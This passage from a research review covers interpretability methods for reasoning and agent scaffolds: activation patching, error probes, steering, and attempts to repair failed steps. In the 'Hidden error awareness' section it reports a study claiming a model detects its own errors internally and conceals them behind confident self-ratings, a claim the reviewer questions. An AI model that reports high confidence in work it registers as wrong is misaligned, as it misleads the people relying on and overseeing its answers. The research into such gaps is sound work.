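A model that can't count a list might be bad at long procedures in general. Dai and Fan tested this with a control in which models followed a chain of pointers, such as "river points to table" and "table points to lamp", until they reached a final word and reported its number. Each step depends on the one before it, as in counting.

A model's counting capacity here means the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. Claude Sonnet 5 had a capacity of 89 items but followed chains of about 300 links. GPT-5.6 Terra had a capacity of 115 but tracked a simple four-state machine through up to 320 inputs with 97% accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a capacity of 352, so these tests, which stopped at 320, couldn't show the same contrast.

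Dai and Fan's explanation is that each link contains a distinct word, so a model can write down the current word and find it again in the prompt. In a row of identical items, a note such as "47 so far" doesn't show which item comes next. Consistent with this account, turning on reasoning made no difference to the median counting capacity across 77 matched pairs of model settings, although it used far more tokens.

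They also copied internal states between runs of a task in which objects swap places. In Gemma 4 26B, copying the states at the end of one history into another often changed the model's answer about where the objects were. When the model could reason before answering, it went back over the written history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

This control tests the behaviour of the three commercial models, not their internal computation, but it limits how far the counting results apply to scaffolds. A scaffold usually writes the current state into each prompt, so a step is often more like following a pointer than counting identical items. Counting failures are most relevant when the state contains a long row of the same symbol, as in Checkers Jumping.

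### Patching across a whole chain of thought

Most patching experiments change the hidden state at one position. This limits their use for studying reasoning, which extends over many tokens. For example, *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) patched only the final token, so it couldn't trace effects through the earlier reasoning.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, extended the method to entire traces. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 simple word problems. The model wrote a chain of thought in the clean run and answered directly in the corrupt run. For each token in the chain and each attention head, they copied the head's output into the corrupt run just after the words "The answer is", and measured how far the next token's probabilities moved towards those of the clean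 run.

Patching one head at a time had little effect, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the three most influential heads for each group, and patched all these heads together. This moved the direct run much closer to the run with reasoning. Copying from the chain for a different problem also helped, though less, so some of the information the heads carry isn't tied to the particular names and numbers.

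Ablation gave a mixed result. With a chain of thought, the model normally solved 65.6% of the problems. Accuracy fell to zero when Dura and colleagues removed one set of the heads they had found, and to 37.5% when they removed random heads. But removing heads chosen by how strongly the answer reacted to random noise also cut accuracy, to 12.5%, so part of the drop may come from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Removing the heads they had found also hurt plain arithmetic without any reasoning text, which suggests that these heads don't serve the chain of thought alone. Each problem accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences between the conditions mean little.

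The method is slow. Patching one token position took about 29.6 seconds on a single professional graphics card, and total time grows in proportion to the trace's length. Even with this tiny model, a trace of 100 tokens would take about 49 minutes, and one of 10,000 tokens would take more than three days. Reasoning models are usually much larger, and a tree search may produce hundreds of such traces for one problem.

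Attribution patching is an alternative that needs less computation. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains, it uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, to estimate the effect of each patch without running it. A researcher could use these estimates to find the important positions and then check only those with real patches.

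Dura and colleagues' traces each came from a single call. Hidden states don't pass from one call to the next, so joining several traces would not be enough to follow an error through a scaffold. A researcher could use patching to find how the model produced a wrong value within a call, then use the scaffold's existing log to see which text it passed to later calls.

### Inside the calls of a web agent

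*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to examining a step in a working scaffold. The paper's agent uses Qwen2.5-7B to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, a program gives the model its task, its earlier actions and a list of available actions, and the model has to pick one from the list. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that wasn't on the list. On a car dealer's website, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

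A probe could often predict this error before the model wrote the first token of its action. Patching showed that the list of actions affected the choice. After the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the list, restoring a clean state raised the probability of the original word by up to 0.36, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. But patching didn't show what in the list caused the error.

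Aghzal and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the errors. Amplifying single feed-forward layers produced invalid actions, but these were nonsense strings, unlike the plausible ones the agent invents on its own. Even the best combination of changes to heads and layers corrected only 8.9% of the errors. The computation seems to be spread over many components.

The source of the information also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before. Scrambling the current list often made no difference in those steps, because the model could copy the element from its history. A researcher who looked only at those steps might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the list.

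Patching is hard to apply to agents because it needs two runs that differ in one controlled way. With the two keys, a researcher can change only the filler. Two steps of a web agent may involve different pages, tasks and histories, so a patch from one to the other would mix many differences. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matching pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen, but this caused an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after one step.

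*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training probes on an agent's hidden states at each step to find where a run starts to go wrong. Probes can locate a change, but they can't show on their own what caused it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that explaining why an agent chose one action doesn't explain why a whole run failed. For example, a bad first click may matter only because the agent never went back.

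There seems to be no published study of a model's hidden states during a tree search, a graph of thoughts or a run of separate calls for subtasks, though one may exist under another name. Related work examines agents, single chains of thought and artificial lookup tasks instead. Nobody seems to have checked, for example, whether a model that labels 10, 13 and 13 "maybe" in the Game of 24 has some internal sign that these numbers can't make 24.

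Such a study looks feasible, and in some ways easier than one on a live website. MAKER uses the same prompt template for every move, so two calls can differ in little more than the position of the disks. The puzzle's rules determine the right answer for each call, which a researcher needs to train a probe. LEAD's experiments found steps that a model got wrong from one starting position and right from another, although the two prompts would still need careful alignment before a patch could be informative. Those experiments used commercial models with private weights, so the researcher would first have to find which steps are hard for an open model.

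## Using an internal diagnosis to repair a failure

The argument for looking inside a model when a step fails assumes that failures that look alike in the text can have different causes, that the right remedy depends on the cause, and that only internal measurements can tell the causes apart. If all three assumptions are true, a scaffold with access only to text will sometimes apply the wrong remedy and have no way to detect the mistake.

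There is fairly good evidence that similar failures have different causes. When a model outputs "banana" instead of "apple", a probe can sometimes read "apple" from the hidden state and sometimes can't. Two models that make the same counting mistake can also respond differently to the same internal change. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Restating a lost value

Karim and colleagues tested an obvious remedy for a value that gets lost in a long prompt. They inserted a short reminder of the correct value into the filler text every 128 tokens, so that a reminder was always near the question. The table shows accuracy over 400 trials per row.

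| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One key, three values | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | One key, three values | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | One key, three values | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the model's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. Karim and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to a different kind of error, which a reminder can't repair, because Llama had stopped outputting any of the possible values. If they are right, this is an example of how the remedy depends on the cause of the failure.

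Their other results fit this explanation less well. Even with reminders, the right word scored on average 1.35 points below the highest-scoring wrong word in the last row, so Llama would often have chosen the wrong word. In a more natural note-reading task with no filler, Gemma 2 9B declined to answer 49% of the time. With reminders, it answered every question correctly, so restating a value can repair this kind of error too.

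The probe also contributed little to the choice of remedy. A program with a list of the possible words can tell whether the model output one of them. The probe results cover only 256 and 512 tokens of filler, so nobody knows whether the hidden state still contained the value at 1,024 tokens, where the reminders worked best. A reminder should help in either case, because it supplies the value again.

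The experimenters knew the true value, but a scaffold may not have it. If the value is the answer to an earlier subproblem, the program has already stored it and can copy it next to the question. MAKER similarly writes the current position of the disks into every prompt. But if the stored value is wrong, the program will copy the error too. Karim and colleagues designed a control with false reminders, which they expected to steer the model towards the wrong answer, but they report results only for true reminders.

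If the value is somewhere in a long document, another model call has to find it first, and that call can also make a mistake. A probe could in principle supply the value, but it was often wrong on the trials where Qwen chose the wrong word, and it could choose only from a short list of known words.

### Hidden error awareness

The strongest evidence against internal repair comes from a study of mathematical reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether a chain of thought had reached the wrong answer, and 100 competition problems were enough to train it.

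They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On 200 new problems attempted by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the 4.87 for its right ones. Using the hidden state after only the first reasoning step, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using that step's text. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them.

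"Conceals" is too strong, because the text classifier only counted words and weighted them by rarity. A language model reading the same step might do much better. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates a week's milk production by multiplying the daily amount by 30, an error that any reader could spot. The early signal may also partly reflect how hard the problem is. The hidden state contains information about the question, so a probe could predict failure before the model has made any mistake.

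The figures also vary between samples. For the same model, the AUROC for complete solutions was 0.95 on 200 problems but 0.80 on a set of 89. The first-step figure of 0.79 comes from the smaller set and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. For four other models, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems.

### Four attempts to use the signal

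Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the answers of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in four ways.

Steering changes the hidden states while the model writes. If w is the direction in which the probe's error score rises fastest, scaled to length 1, the program replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

where α sets the strength. The best result was a gain of 4 percentage points for the 7B model. The same strength cost the 3B model 6 points.

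For selection, they sampled 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model and 70% for the larger, while a majority vote gave 75% for both. For about 90% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was right, so a better selection method could have raised accuracy further.

Prompting the models to correct themselves didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 3 points when they revised every solution and rose by 1 point when they revised only the solutions known to be wrong.

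The last method was activation patching, tested on problems that a model solved only some of the time. Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35% and left the 7B model's at 33%. An equal mix of the old and new states reduced accuracy to 0% for the 3B model and 7% for the 7B model.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. A diagnostic signal could still be useful to a scaffold if it helped choose the next step, so the failure of selection is the most damaging result for this purpose.

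A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can fail at selecting among solutions to the same problem, because the AUROC compares solutions to different problems and a probe can score well by recognising hard problems. Yuan and colleagues checked this on 18 problems for which the 3B model had produced both right and wrong solutions. The wrong ones scored higher by 0.55 standard deviations on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 14 such problems, the right solutions scored slightly higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

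The patching result is weaker evidence. Two solutions to the same problem use different words, so a hidden state copied from one may be inserted at a different step of the other. Mixing the two states equally did more harm than replacing one completely, which suggests that the patches disrupted the computation in general.

One variant did seem to help. Subtracting the error direction on these mixed-outcome problems raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages would fit a set of 15 problems, where the gain would be two more correct solutions. A test of that size is far too small to settle whether the intervention works. The study is good evidence that this probe and these interventions don't fix mathematical reasoning, but it leaves open whether the internal states that lead to errors could be corrected in some other way.

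### A similar result in medicine

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model identified only 65 of the 144 hazards in its own responses.

The best internal intervention tested, a form of steering, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method clamped internal features associated with hazards and changed nothing. A third, used on a different model, corrected 17 missed hazards but spoiled 25 correct detections, about the same result as changing features at random.

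The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote is probably smaller than it looks. The model's detection rate was measured by a keyword search of its responses, and a better search raised it from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had the easier task of recognising where a case came from, rather than whether it was dangerous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Even so, most of the repairs failed, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results.

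### Internal signals that did help

Error signals can affect what a model does. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge its answers and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. They found an error signal at the line break right after the answer, before any instruction to check it.

Scrambling the answer inside the model left it barely able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at that line break recovered about 74% of this ability. Restoring some later positions recovered none of it, although a probe could read the same information there. A probe can therefore find information where the model may not use it, but an error signal at some positions can be causal, at least for the model's judgment of an answer.

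The signal also helped predict which errors the model could fix. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities were no better than chance. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues suggest allowing a second attempt only when the signal is favourable, but they haven't tested this. With an AUROC of 0.61, the gain would probably be small.

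Steering has improved error correction in at least one experiment. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. The models often gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning never corrected the mistake. The researchers computed a "critique vector" by subtracting the average hidden state in normal runs from the average in runs where the model recovered this way. Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's hidden states raised accuracy after a planted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

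However, planted errors are unlike the ones models make on their own. In ordinary runs, when the reasoning ended in a wrong result, the model almost never corrected it in the final answer. On four standard mathematics tests with four models, adding the vector raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 2. Most of the changes were small.

A more detailed diagnosis may allow more precise repairs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B with components whose features are easier to interpret. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output, then trained a classifier on the shapes of these graphs. The classifier detected wrong arithmetic steps with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with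 0.76 for the best simpler method.

The graphs of wrong steps differed between arithmetic, logic and word problems, which supports the premise that failures have different causes. In exploratory tests, Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features. They consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

Yuan and colleagues mention a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, in which a probe did help to choose among several solutions. Changing a model's internal states can also shorten reasoning without diagnosing an error. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), rotating a single hidden state per question produced correct answers more often than the chains of thought used to compute the rotation, with far fewer tokens.

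### Flagging a step and repeating it

An experiment on addition comes closest to a scaffold that acts on an internal diagnosis. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on the small model Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of sums such as "327+471=". The probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to get the first digit wrong. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on additions inside word problems.

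When the probe flagged a step, the program added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. Of 685 steps, the probe flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 right ones unchanged.

The diagnosis worked much better than the remedy. A calculator could have computed every flagged sum correctly. It could also have checked all 685 sums without a probe, so a scaffold doesn't need an internal signal for addition. Internal diagnosis might be more useful for steps that code can't check.

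A simple model shows how much the remedy matters. Let e be the share of steps that are wrong, h the share of wrong steps that the signal flags and c the share of those that the remedy corrects. Let f be the share of right steps that the signal flags by mistake and s the share of those that the remedy spoils. The change in the share of right steps is then

e · h · c − (1 − e) · f · s

Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong and the signal flags 90% of them. A remedy that corrects 12% of the flagged errors raises step accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If the signal also flags 10% of the correct steps and the remedy spoils one in ten of those, accuracy falls by 0.9 points, leaving a net gain of about 0.2. With the same signal, a remedy that always works, like the calculator, adds 9 points.

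Locating an error may be enough to repair it, even if the cause is unknown. *AhaPro* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models were unreliable at correcting themselves without feedback, but telling them where their mistake was could help. Thought-ICS also relies on the error's location, which it gets from the text.

In *The cognitive companion* (2026), Khan and Khan tested a probe for agents that checks Gemma 4 E4B's hidden states for signs of repetition, drift or lack of progress, and adds short guidance to the next prompt when it detects them. The probe added no measurable running time, while a monitor that used extra model calls added about 11%. The probe improved results on average, but guidance made no difference or did harm on more structured tasks. They describe the work as a feasibility study because they had only 35 training examples with approximate labels and ran each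 condition three times.

### Closed weights, cost and simpler remedies

Many scaffolds call commercial models whose hidden states are private. The companies that run these models could compute an error score from those states and return it with the text, as some already do with token probabilities. Until they do, a developer can use internal signals only with open models. Diagnosing an open model doesn't reliably help with a closed one, because two models may fail in the same way for different reasons.

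The amount of computation required is a strong objection to patching and to Zhao and colleagues' graphs, but a weak one to probes. Once trained, a linear probe needs one small calculation on numbers that the model has already produced, while a vote needs several complete answers. A developer could use patching or the graphs once to study a recurring failure, then run only a probe in the scaffold. The probe still needs labelled examples, and it may have to be retrained for each subject, since Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probe was hardly better than chance on commonsense science questions.

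The models in these experiments are also small by current standards. Yuan and colleagues tried the repairs only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained probes on models of up to 72 billion parameters and got an AUROC of 0.98 for the largest, though only in cross-validation on the 100 training problems. The existing evidence doesn't show whether larger models would make better use of a warning or make fewer errors that a simple probe can detect.

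The most serious objection is that text-only methods already repair some failures without a diagnosis. LEAD gets past some hard steps by starting from earlier positions, without identifying why those steps are hard. Text-only tests can also help tell causes apart, so for many failures internal measurements are not the only way to do this. A program can restate a value and check whether the answer changes, or supply an intermediate result as *STaD* does.

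Using an internal diagnosis to repair a failure is most plausible when the failure leaves no trace in the text, such as when a model gives the same wrong answer to a step every time. A vote will quickly settle on that answer, but a probe might still detect the error. The probe's score of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among samples, is encouraging, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test the probe separately on wrong answers that all the samples shared.

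### What a guided scaffold could do

A scaffold could add an internal signal to the inputs for its existing rules. The program would call the model, read the signal along with the text, and then accept the step or choose a remedy. The table lists the main options and how far researchers have tested them.

| Signal | Response | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The step is probably wrong | Sample or prompt for it again | Sun and colleagues corrected up to 11.8% of flagged addition errors |
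| The step is probably wrong, and code can do it | Call a tool | Untested with an internal trigger, and code can often check every step anyway |
| The right value has a low score, or no possible value is in the lead | Restate the value near the question | Restating works well with the true value, but nobody has tested the trigger |
| The model is unlikely to correct the error itself | Split the step further or use another model | Kumaran and colleagues tested the prediction but not the response |
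| An agent is repeating itself or drifting | Add guidance to the next prompt | Khan and Khan found mixed results in a small pilot |
| One complete solution has a lower error score than the rest | Return that solution | Worse than a majority vote in Yuan and colleagues' test |
| The case is probably a hazard that the model missed | Send it to a person | Basu and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it |

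Restating a stored value takes so little compute that a scaffold can do it in every prompt, so a trigger would add little. Splitting a step, calling a stronger model or involving a person costs more, so triggering these remedies with a signal that is right most of the time could save money, even if the signal doesn't identify the cause of the error. To show that the cause matters, an experiment would have to use the signal to choose between two remedies, then compare the result with a scaffold that chooses between the same remedies from the text alone, at the same cost. None of these studies made that comparison.
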